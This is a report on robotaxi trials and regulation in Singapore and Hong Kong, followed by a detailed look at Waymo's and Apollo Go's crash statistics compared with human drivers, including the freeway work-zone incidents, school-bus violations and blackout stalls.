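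### Why shuttles, and why Punggol

Punggol has railway stations, but many residents live too far away to walk to one comfortably. Full-sized buses are expensive to run for this "first and last mile" between home and station, because each trip is short and carries few people. LTA wants self-driving buses to cover these trips alongside ordinary buses and on-demand shuttles, according to its *CONNECT* newsletter. Grab's planned stops include clinics, markets, schools and Punggol Coast station. The government had also chosen Punggol for testing robots and other machines that use AI.

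Fixed routes make testing more manageable because a company can drive the same few kilometres hundreds of times, learn each junction, and keep safety operators on familiar roads. On-demand travel loses some of that advantage, since the cars use more roads and meet more kinds of crossing. The November near miss happened on a route that Grab was adding for on-demand travel. The shuttles also stay off expressways, according to LTA's *Fact or Fiction* (2026). Expressways have caused Waymo the most trouble in California.

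However, trials on fixed routes give little evidence of whether a robotaxi can take a passenger anywhere in the city. The service is also less convenient than a taxi because riders have to walk to a stop and wait, which may be why respondents to LTA's surveys asked for direct trips.

LTA has been cautious with larger vehicles too. It had planned to run six driverless buses on services 400 and 191 from mid-2026. In October it dropped the plan in favour of smaller trials and described its approach as "phased and calibrated", according to AsiaOne's *LTA drops plan to trial driverless buses on 2 SBS Transit routes* (2026).

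The next public rides are also likely to be in shuttles. The ride-hailing firm Tada and the resort island of Sentosa plan to start service in early 2027 with eight-seat WeRide vehicles on set routes.

### Waymo's plan for 2028

On 18 September 2026, days after setting out its Tokyo plans, Waymo announced it would come to Singapore in partnership with the Ministry of Transport and LTA. AsiaOne's *Waymo's driverless Jaguar fleet to hit Singapore roads in 2028* (2026) reports that the first electric Jaguar I-PACE cars would arrive within a few months, and that Waymo's specialists would drive them manually in 2027 so that the company could adapt its software to local roads and weather. Waymo aims to open a driverless service, booked through its own app, in 2028.

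After manual driving, Waymo would still have to test the software with a safety operator, pass LTA's assessments and remove the operator. In Tokyo the company began manual driving in April 2025 and hopes to open in 2027. If manual driving in Singapore began early in 2027 and the work went at a similar pace, the service would open there between late 2028 and 2029. Waymo may move faster in Singapore because its software will already be able to drive on the left, but the city's frequent heavy rain could slow it down.

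In Tokyo, Waymo gets its customers through GO, and Nihon Kotsu looks after the cars. Waymo named no local taxi company in its Singapore announcement, so it may have to build or hire its own depots and street crews there. It would also compete directly with Grab, which already has the city's riders on its app.

The government will not let self-driving vehicles "run ahead of our ability to retrain and support affected drivers", in LTA's words, and Waymo cannot meet that condition by itself. Singapore has more than 70,000 taxi and private-hire drivers, a number Siow compared in July with about 20 self-driving vehicles. Grab's 50 cars would barely change the comparison, but a fleet as large as Waymo's in the Bay Area would change it much more.

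### Apollo Go did not arrive

In July 2025 Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, seemed likely to reach Singapore first. Paul Tan's Automotive News, in *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service to launch in Singapore, Malaysia end-2025* (2025), passed on a report from unnamed sources that Baidu was talking to local taxi operators and wanted to start by the end of that year. Baidu planned to use partners' fleets rather than own many cars.

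Baidu had not started a service by that date. In September 2026 AsiaOne counted Waymo as the third self-driving operator in Singapore, after Grab and ComfortDelGro, and the passenger distances Wong cites from LTA's December report are for Grab, ComfortDelGro and WeRide. The reason the plan stalled isn't public. One likely reason is that WeRide and Pony.ai signed up Grab and ComfortDelGro two months after the report of Baidu's plan, which left Baidu without the largest ride-hailing app or the largest taxi fleet as a partner. Baidu itself had not announced the date, and talks with possible partners often end without a deal.

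### A fixed number of cars

Singapore can influence how many robotaxis it gets by limiting car registrations. Since 1990 anyone registering a car has needed a certificate of entitlement, which lasts ten years. LTA auctions the certificates twice a month, and the supply depends mainly on how many old vehicles leave the road. In 2018 LTA set the permitted growth in the number of cars at zero, although it has since released some extra certificates. The price of a car certificate passed S$100,000 in 2025.

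A company that wanted 1,000 robotaxis under this system would need 1,000 certificates, most of which would come from cars that other owners had given up. Taxi companies have not had to bid for certificates, and pay a price based on recent auctions. Buyers of private-hire cars bid against families. How a robotaxi company got its certificates would therefore depend largely on whether the government classed its vehicles as taxis, private-hire cars or a new category.

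The price would not deter a busy fleet. Spread over ten years, S$100,000 comes to about S$27 a day. For a car that gives 24 rides a day, roughly what Waymo's Bay Area cars seem to manage, that is a little over S$1 a ride. A family that makes three trips a day in its own car pays about S$9 a trip. If robotaxi companies had to bid, they could afford to outbid many households, and robotaxis would gradually replace private cars, which advocates elsewhere can only hope will happen.

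A quota on cars does not limit how far they drive, though. A robotaxi that takes over a family's certificate could drive several times as far as the family's car did, making the roads busier even if the number of cars stayed the same.

The government may also choose not to apply the quota strictly. According to a November headline in The Business Times, Wong's newspaper, Siow ruled out a cap on autonomous vehicles because of growing transport needs. That could mean there will be no special limit on top of the certificates, which would keep the total number of cars fixed, or that robotaxis will get certificates from outside the normal supply, which would let the total grow.

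### A price on busy roads

Since 1998, Singapore's electronic road pricing system has charged vehicles as they pass under gantries on busy roads, at rates that depend on the place and the time of day. LTA raises the rate when traffic falls below a target speed and lowers it when the road clears.

A company pays the same charge when an empty robotaxi enters the centre at rush hour as when a full one does, so it has a reason to park empty cars or send them elsewhere. San Francisco's tax on rides doesn't give companies that reason. Singapore's charge also covers ordinary taxis and private cars, so the complaint that a robotaxi fee would push riders towards human drivers doesn't apply to it.

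Most road-pricing gantries stand on expressways and around the centre, so the operator of a shuttle that circles Punggol all day would pay little or nothing. Since 2023 LTA has been fitting vehicles with units for a satellite-based system that could eventually charge by distance on any road. Singapore could then charge a company for every empty kilometre, the kind of charge proposed in the failed Washington, D.C., bill, but the government has not committed to charging by distance.

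California has no quota on cars and no general charge for using busy streets. Singapore is both a city and a country, so one authority approves self-driving cars, allocates the certificates, sets the road charges and plans the bus routes.

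## Hong Kong's trials of Apollo Go

Hong Kong has no paid robotaxi rides yet, but it has gone further than Tokyo or Singapore in testing cars with nobody at the wheel. Baidu's Apollo Go has run such cars on public roads around the airport since 27 July 2026, although they may not carry passengers. In September the government said it would start taking applications for commercial services before the end of the year.

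### From the airport into the city

Hong Kong's early trials followed a 2017 government plan for a "smart city". They mostly used slow shuttles on closed or partly closed sites such as the Science Park and private housing estates, according to the news agency 香港中通社's *“車內無司機”* (2026). New licensing rules in 2024 let companies test on specified public roads, and Baidu received the first pilot licence that November.

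| Date | What changed for Apollo Go |
| --- | --- |
| November 2024 | First pilot licence, for Airport Island, where the international airport stands |
| 7 November 2025 | Approved start of tests in Kowloon East, with 10 cars |
| February 2026 | Airport Island route extends to Tung Chung and Sunny Bay; remote operators start watching the airport cars, with an operator still aboard |
| 27 July 2026 | Tests on Airport Island with nobody at the wheel; remote monitoring added in Tung Chung and Sunny Bay, with an operator still aboard |

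Apollo Go also tests around Cyberport, a business park in the south of Hong Kong Island. The February change mainly affected the kind of street the cars use, taking them from the airport's roads into the centre of Tung Chung, a new town. The route now spans 43.2 kilometres, according to Gasgoo's *Apollo Go Connects Hong Kong Airport Island to Tung Chung Across Districts*. China Daily (2026) reported that by January the cars could drive at up to 50 kilometres an hour where the speed limit allowed.

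The Transport Department, which licenses the trials, moved to driverless cars in two steps. From February, a backup operator, Hong Kong's term for a safety operator, sat at the wheel of each airport car while someone in a control room watched it. Five months later, the department let Baidu remove the operator from the car. The department had examined the test reports, inspected the site several times and found no abnormalities, according to its *TD approves expansion of autonomous vehicles trial in North Lantau*. The driverless route includes roundabouts and junctions where the car must give way, and the cars ran steadily in rain on the first day, according to the government news service's *自動車無人駕駛測試首日運作暢順* (2026).

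### What "driverless" covers

The Transport Department's *Conditions of Pilot Licence* (2026) lists the limits that took effect on 27 July. Twenty of Baidu's cars may run on Airport Island without an operator aboard, but no more than three at a time. They may drive from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., and must stop when the Hong Kong Observatory issues a rainstorm warning or a storm signal of No. 8 or above. Baidu must tow a car or carry it on another vehicle to move it between permitted areas.

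Each driverless car has its own remote operator, who is allowed to watch only that car and can take control of it, so Baidu's trials in Hong Kong save no labour yet. Waymo, by comparison, had about one remote agent for every 43 cars in February. The Hong Kong trials do test whether the software can cope when the person who might take over is some distance away and depends on a data connection.

On the other routes, a car may carry up to two passengers in the back seats, with a backup operator in front. The passengers must be public officers such as legislators and district councillors, other people the department has approved, or, on one of the airport routes, Airport Authority staff. Baidu must register their names in advance. Ordinary residents can ride only at public events that the department has confirmed, and Baidu may not charge them. The licence also bars Baidu from using the cars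 for hire or as taxis.

### Who answers for the car

The 2024 Road Traffic (Autonomous Vehicles) Regulation sets fairly clear duties for when someone sits in the driver's seat. That person must watch the road, take over when necessary, drive manually whenever the automated mode ends, and obey the laws that apply to any driver. The company must insure its cars against injury and damage to other people and fit each car with a data recorder to help investigators. Anyone who uses a car on the road in breach of the licence, or lets someone else do so, faces a fine and two years in prison.

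It is less clear who is responsible for a mistake when nobody is in the car. The condition that applies drivers' law to backup operators mentions only the operator aboard. Remote operators must watch the car and take over when needed, and a supervisor in the control room must make sure they are sober, rested and not using unauthorised devices. But the licence conditions do not specify whether the operator, Baidu or the network is at fault if a slow connection makes a remote operator react half a second late. 香港中通社 lists accident liability and insurance among the legal arrangements that Hong Kong still has to improve. Compulsory insurance makes this uncertainty tolerable for three test cars, but a company running hundreds would want clear rules on liability.

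### How a trial grows

A company that wants more roads, cars or hours applies to change its licence. The Commissioner for Transport, Winnie Tse, then considers the conditions the software can handle, the relevant national or international standards and the test conditions on the road. She can also change a licence without an application, after giving written notice, and can order the company to demonstrate a car or hand it over for testing. None of these changes requires new legislation, which helps explain how Baidu went from its first licence to an empty driver's seat in 20 months.

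Baidu must report to the department every month on system failures, takeovers by each kind of operator, near misses, data link delays and public complaints. Those numbers would show how well the software drives, but the licence does not require anyone to publish them. The July announcement describes the trials' safety, stability and smoothness as satisfactory but does not include how often a person had to take over. Singapore's new quarterly reports are more informative to outsiders because they describe individual incidents.

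### Ten hours of Waymo

By 23 July 2026 the department had issued eight licences for 65 vehicles, which had driven more than 240,000 kilometres (about 150,000 miles) in total, according to 香港中通社's *香港運輸署批准機場島進行無人駕駛測試* (2026). Waymo's passenger service in California drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, a rate that would cover Hong Kong's total in about ten hours.

The Hong Kong total may also include very little driving by anyone except Baidu. Yang Nan, a Baidu vice-president, told reporters at the same announcement that Apollo Go alone had passed 240,000 kilometres by the end of May. Either the other licence holders had hardly driven, or the department and the company were using the same figure for different totals. Baidu had 50 vehicles in Hong Kong in July, including 30 in North Lantau, and had run up to 20 at once, according to 香港中通社's *香港自動駕駛測試里數破24萬公里* (2026).

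A backup operator sat at the wheel for all of that distance. As in Singapore, the distance is also too short for a smooth record to be good evidence of safety.

### A world first?

Baidu says its July tests were the world's first fully driverless tests on public roads in a place with left-hand traffic. Global Times reported the claim in *World’s first fully driverless road test in right-hand-drive, left-hand-traffic system* (2026), citing Baidu. The Transport Department made a narrower claim, calling the tests a milestone for Hong Kong.

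Taken literally, Baidu's claim is wrong, because Japan also drives on the left and Eiheiji's driverless carts got their permit more than three years earlier. But those carts were slow and ran on a former railway line, so a narrower claim may well be right. Apollo Go seems to be the first robotaxi service to test ordinary cars without an operator aboard in mixed traffic on the left. Waymo still had taxi drivers in its Tokyo cars in September, and the shuttles in Punggol still carry safety operators.

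Although Hong Kong is a right-hand-drive market, Baidu's cars there have their steering wheels on the left and need a special permit for it. The left-hand layout makes little difference to the software, which uses sensors all around the car, but it affects where passengers get out and how easily a backup operator can see past a bus.

Baidu argues that Hong Kong's tests will let it move quickly into other cities with left-hand traffic, such as London. TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026) reported that Baidu began road tests in London in late July with Uber and Freenow, Lyft's taxi app. Zhang Xinyu, who chairs a smart-transport alliance in Hong Kong, thinks that about a year and a half of trials has probably solved the problem of adapting software from mainland roads. However, the evidence from driverless cars comes only from Airport Island, which has far fewer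 pedestrians and parked vans than Mong Kok or central London.

### The other entrants

WeRide, another large Chinese developer, is working in Hong Kong with the coach operator Kwoon Chung, whose smart-transport arm has a pilot licence for WeRide's GXR robotaxi. The two companies are developing a right-hand-drive version with Farizon for a commercial service in the city, but Gasgoo gave no date for the car or the service. Pony.ai has tested on partly closed sites near the airport and hopes to move into the urban area.

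The project with the firmest date is a short link between West Kowloon station, where high-speed trains arrive from the mainland, and Kowloon station on the Airport Express line. The rail operator MTR and the Airport Authority expect to open it in the second quarter of 2027. On 11 August the Transport Department licensed four cars for the route. They will use Jordan Road and other busy streets, with a backup operator in each car, according to the department's *TD approves pilot licence for autonomous vehicles trial for West Kowloon* and its Chinese counterpart. The link will test the cars in a crowded district, but passengers will be able to travel between only two points, as on Singapore's fixed routes.

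Several smaller trials also connect stations and transport hubs.

- Seven light buses have a licence to run between the Hong Kong port of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau and the airport's SKYCITY development (Hong Kong's Transport Department's *TD issues pilot licence for autonomous vehicles to approve cross-district trial*).
- Two light buses have one for the route between the Science Park and University Station (Hong Kong's Transport Department's *TD approves pilot licence for autonomous vehicles trial*).
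- A 20-seat bus with public funding runs on North Lantau, testing cameras that should shorten its reaction time (香港中通社's *香港運輸署批出自動駕駛巴士先導牌照* (2026)).

### When paid rides could start

John Lee, Hong Kong's chief executive, gave the 2026 Policy Address on 16 September. The address uses the city's first five-year plan as its blueprint, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Hong Kong’s 2026 Policy Address* (2026). Tse said on 28 September that the two documents set a clear direction for self-driving vehicles, and that the department would start accepting applications for commercial operation, one project at a time, before the end of the year. The government news service's *自動車商業化運作年內接受申請* (2026) also reports that driverless tests began in September at the bridge port's automated car parks.

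Accepting an application is an early step. Officials have been studying how to allow what they call a certain degree of commercial service through individual pilots in defined areas, according to the government news service's *西九空鐵聯運自動車測試項目獲批* (2026). Baidu would need new licence conditions before it could charge passengers, and its Hong Kong operation was still in driverless testing in mid-November. Paid rides are therefore very unlikely before 2027, and the first will probably be limited to a few routes or one district.

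The government has industrial as well as transport aims. Its 2025 Policy Address proposed using Hong Kong as a platform from which self-driving firms could expand into other right-hand-drive markets. A small, well-supervised trial can serve the industrial aim even if few residents ever ride in the cars.

### Baidu's base in mainland China

Baidu has only 50 cars in Hong Kong but far more experience in mainland China. It launched Apollo Go in August 2021 and expanded it to about 20 mainland cities, including Beijing, Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Wuhan, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, Apollo Go had driven more than 350 million kilometres, of which more than 240 million (about 150 million miles) were fully driverless. Waymo's comparable figure was 271 million rider-only miles as of June.

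In the third quarter Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) across all its cities, according to 杨. That is less than two-thirds of what Waymo's passenger service drove in California alone. Baidu's results for the quarter, as 杨 reports them, include growth figures for particular places but no total for rides. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% on the previous quarter, and the fleet in Dubai had doubled.

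A year earlier, Baidu did publish a total. Apollo Go gave 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, about three times as many as in the same quarter of 2024, China Daily reported. That is about 34,000 rides a day. Cars in Wuhan have averaged at most 20 rides a day each, and at that rate Apollo Go would have needed about 1,700 cars.

The missing total for 2026 probably has a lot to do with Wuhan, which had been Apollo Go's largest driverless service. The service area was 3,000 square kilometres, nearly three times the land area of Hong Kong, and FintecDaily reports that each car covered its own costs. Baidu suspended the whole service on 1 April, the day after a system failure left about a hundred cars stuck. The authorities froze new robotaxi permits across China for several months and lifted the freeze in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation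 des robotaxis*).

Rides in Wuhan resumed at the beginning of August in the development zone and the districts of Caidian and Hanyang (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). The cars kept to suburban roads and away from the busiest shopping areas. Riders in the development zone could book and finish trips, but users in Caidian reported long waits with no car accepting their orders, according to FintecDaily. By early September Baidu had not publicly explained what caused the failure or what it had changed.

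Hong Kong's Transport Department approved driverless tests while Apollo Go's Wuhan service was still shut, basing its decision on the trials in Hong Kong. A similar failure in Hong Kong would be small, because only three cars can run without an operator aboard and each has a person watching it. To make money, a commercial fleet would need more than three such cars and fewer than one person watching each car.

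## Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the American city streets where they run. Outside researchers have reached the same conclusion using crash reports that Waymo must file under federal rules. No other robotaxi company has published enough data to support the same claim about its cars, and Apollo Go, the company furthest along in Hong Kong, has published very little. Waymo's record covers hardly any freeway driving and leaves out failures in which nobody gets hurt, such as a fleet stalling in a power cut.

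### How Waymo builds the comparison

The basic method is to compare crashes per mile for robotaxis and human drivers. But the two crash counts come from different kinds of records. Robotaxi companies have to report even very minor collisions, while many people never report theirs. Waymo tries to make the records comparable in six steps.

1. It takes its own crashes from the reports that robotaxi companies must file with the federal regulator NHTSA. It counts those in which somebody got hurt, an airbag went off in any vehicle, or somebody suffered a serious injury or died.
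2. It drops crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, and those in which the car stood in a legal parking space, because police records would not count that vehicle either.
3. For human drivers, it takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from state records for the same counties, and keeps only passenger vehicles.
4. It raises the human injury rate, because researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police.
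5. It weights the human rate by district. If the robotaxis do a fifth of their driving downtown, downtown's human crash rate gets a fifth of the weight.
6. It leaves out freeways.

Both rates count the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. A collision between two human-driven cars adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision involving a Waymo usually adds only one to Waymo's. National statistics often give crashes instead, about 1.9 per million miles, when the matching figure for vehicles is 3.3. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate with the lower figure overstates its crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

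The correction for unreported injuries widens Waymo's lead the most. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag and serious-injury crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the state mileage records are annual averages. Crashes are more frequent late at night, so if robotaxis do more night driving than private cars, the comparison makes them look slightly less safe than they are.

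### Results over 271 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and numbers of crashes avoided that it publishes. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, treating the human figure as exact.

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
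| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo had 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Human drivers' results vary more by city than Waymo's do.

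| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction | Serious crashes, Waymo and expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 1 and 9 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 2 and 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0 and 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 and 4 |
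| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0 and 2 |

Waymo's injury rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city measured, while the rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's percentage improvement over human drivers in a city therefore depends largely on how often people crash there. A robotaxi could drive as well in Tokyo, Singapore or Hong Kong as in San Francisco and still show a smaller improvement.

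Most of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller, with 88 against 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and it is usually the other driver who fails to stop.

### Three serious crashes

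The 95% figure for serious crashes is based on three crashes. A count that small could be low by chance, and the true average over that distance could be nearly nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure. The count could also rise because Waymo grades these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes among the unknown cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

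City figures for serious crashes are much weaker evidence. Waymo cited Atlanta as a clear illustration of its safety because its cars had no serious crashes in their first 5.4 million miles there, while an average driver would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would also have had none about three times in ten. Atlanta's injury crashes are far better evidence, because Waymo's cars had about 7 by June, compared with 56 expected for human drivers.

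### Deaths

At least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo. In both cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla going about 95 miles per hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website about robot liability. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that had stopped during a turn, and another car then struck the rider. Waymo's total is three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most one other crash could have been fatal, not counting any that still lack a police report.

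Two deaths are too few to prove much. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If driverless cars killed people at this rate, the chance of no deaths over *n* hundred million miles would be about e^(−1.09*n*). That chance falls to 5% when *n* is 2.75, so the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death.

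Waymo has now driven almost exactly that far, but with two deaths on record, so the same test takes about 580 million miles. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027 if nobody else died.

RAND's test also puts a small fleet at a disadvantage. Its benchmark for human driving divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, whereas a crash between a Waymo and a speeding Tesla counts fully against Waymo's miles. A fairer measure is how often a vehicle is in a fatal crash, whoever caused it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports 4,895 such involvements for human drivers in Waymo's four main areas from 2021 to 2024, over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. That is about 2.2 per 100 million miles, or six over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars were in fatal crashes at the same rate,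 the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, and of three or fewer about 15%.

The expected number of deaths is probably below six, because the human figure includes faster streets than those Waymo mostly uses. Waymo's record on deaths looks better than that of human drivers, but this is not yet proven. The company does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough.

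### What other researchers found

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. Waymo raises the human crash numbers to account for unreported crashes, but Teoh and colleagues reduce the robotaxi numbers instead. They read the federal reports on every robotaxi crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and counted only those they judged a reasonable person would have called the police about. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

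After removing duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They discarded those in car parks, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes, which left 736 with a usable description. Of these, 159 passed the test, and 64 of the 159 involved a driverless Waymo.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). They hit the vehicle in front 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often, although chance could explain the second difference. The lower rate of rear impacts is some evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis brake so abruptly that other drivers run into them.

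The researchers judged each crash from a short company description, which is subjective, but their judgments are consistent with how often the reports mention the police. The police come up in 16% of the cases the researchers called minor, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of those they thought people would report.

In this study, Waymo had only 35% fewer crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, probably because California police data miss many crashes that cause only property damage. Waymo (2025) explained this gap in the data when it stopped displaying comparisons of all police-reported crashes, and Streetsblog (2026) also suspected inconsistent reporting. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human rate of 1.27. Austin was the one city where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, but that result is based on only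 two crashes in just over half a million miles.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used an earlier version of the company's method. Over 56.7 million miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes at intersections was 96% below the human rate, with a range of 87% to 99%. Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied. The results have barely changed since, although Waymo has now driven nearly five times as far.

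Insurance claims provide another check on safety, because an insurer pays a liability claim only when its customer appears to be at fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims against human drivers from the same postal areas. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower and its injury claims 92% lower, according to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

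Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human drivers in recent cars that had modern safety features, and the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Waymo's newer fleet therefore explains little of its advantage, at least for crashes in which the robotaxi might be liable.

All of these rates depend on Waymo's own count of its miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids mileage and examines only whether driverless cars have the same sorts of crashes as human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify company descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and compared them with a national sample of police reports.

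Turns across oncoming traffic made up less than half as large a share of robotaxi crashes as of human drivers' crashes, and crashes with no other vehicle made up at most slightly more than half as large a share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, robotaxis were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead, while human drivers are in each position equally often. These results cannot show that robotaxis crash less, but they fit the pattern in Waymo's figures. The rear-end result also holds, on a small sample, when Jang excludes the dominant operator.

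Waymo reported 201 collisions to California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove 18% farther. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters, as Hubbard noted. The state counts even slight contact, so this rate is much higher than the injury rate and has no good equivalent for human drivers. Other drivers cause many of these contacts. The fall is a good sign, but three months may be too short to tell a real improvement from a quiet summer.

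### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reported that critics want more independent research because most of the studies come from Waymo or its partners. The institute's study and Jang's paper largely address this complaint. Waymo also publishes the identifying number of each crash it counts, so anyone can check the crash against the federal file. The distance driven is harder to check because California is the only state where a regulator receives regular mileage reports. A false total there would put Waymo's permit at risk.

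Robotaxis are sometimes empty when they crash, so there is no passenger to injure. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash hurts somebody.

Waymo's injury rate is lower partly because some of its cars are empty when they crash, but most of the difference remains after a rough correction using the institute's figures. Of the 33 crashes with passengers aboard, 15 caused or may have caused an injury, compared with six of the 31 crashes with empty cars. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those with passengers, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%.

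Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes are down by 82% too. The fall in injured pedestrians and cyclists does not depend on passengers either. Each robotaxi trip also involves empty miles. Dividing Waymo's injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger, estimated from the share it reported for California, gives about 1.3 per million miles, still roughly a third of the human rate.

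Others think the human benchmark is too easy to beat, and Streetsblog called it "way too low" in a headline. The average includes people who are drunk, tired, speeding or looking at a phone, and a city might reasonably want a machine to match a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate question, and caution that crashing less often than human drivers does not by itself make a service safe.

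Waymo uses such a model driver, one who is sober and watching the danger, when it tests its software in simulation. It cannot calculate a crash rate for this driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Its closest evidence is a reconstruction of fatal crashes on suburban roads in Chandler, Arizona. In the company's own simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

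A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace today's drivers should compare them with the average driver, but a particular crash should be judged against what an attentive driver would have done. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under six, sooner than an attentive person could have managed. The crash counts as one injury crash in the statistics, but the investigators also have to ask whether the car should have been going slower outside a school at drop-off time.

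### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash rates don't capture errors such as driving into a closed lane without hitting anyone; those miles count as safe. Waymo could therefore have an excellent crash rate and still lose its access to California's freeways.

The November ban followed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes in less than six weeks. In the final days, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on U.S. 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol slows every lane of a freeway. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the Department of Motor Vehicles as citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Workers and equipment were present, and restrictions and fixes made after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem. The ban lasts until Waymo convinces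 the department that its remedy works.

People also drive into work zones, and about 900 people a year die in work zones in the US, mostly in crashes with human drivers. Nobody counts how often human drivers enter closed lanes without hitting anything, so Waymo's 11 incidents can't be compared with a human rate. The stronger argument for the ban is that the cars repeated a mistake after Waymo had tried to correct it.

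School buses show the same weakness. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign, because a child who steps out from behind the bus may be impossible to avoid. In the autumn of 2025 the Austin school district counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses, some of them after an update meant to prevent this. Waymo recalled its fleet's software that December. Apparently none of these cases injured a child, so they do not appear in the crash statistics.

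The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 showed that remote assistance can be overwhelmed. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in so fast that some cars waited in the road for an answer. On an ordinary day, robotaxis in California stop for remote help about 1,760 times, or four times per hundred rides, by Hubbard's figures. A blackout can bring much of a day's requests within an hour or two.

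Waymo also recalled its cars earlier in 2026 over flooded roads, and the 4 July crowds in San Francisco led to another jam. Stopping protects passengers, so the fleet's crash figures can look good on such days. But stopped cars can also delay an ambulance, and robotaxi crash reports would not include the patient. Cities could record these delays, but no public count allows a comparison with human drivers, who also block fire engines.

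### Apollo Go's record

Baidu, which owns Apollo Go, has published one figure that resembles a crash rate. In late 2025 it said its cars had an airbag deployment about once every 10 million kilometres, or 0.16 per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.05 counting only airbags in its own cars and 0.29 counting those in any vehicle involved. Baidu's rate could be better or worse than Waymo's, depending on which airbags it counts. Baidu has not published a human benchmark for the same streets.

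Outsiders know the rest mainly from individual incidents. In July 2024, an Apollo Go car in Wuhan hit a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing against the light. In August 2025, another drove into a construction pit in Chongqing, though its passenger was unhurt. Waymo's cars have also had trouble with work zones, but a single case doesn't show how common the problem is for Apollo Go.

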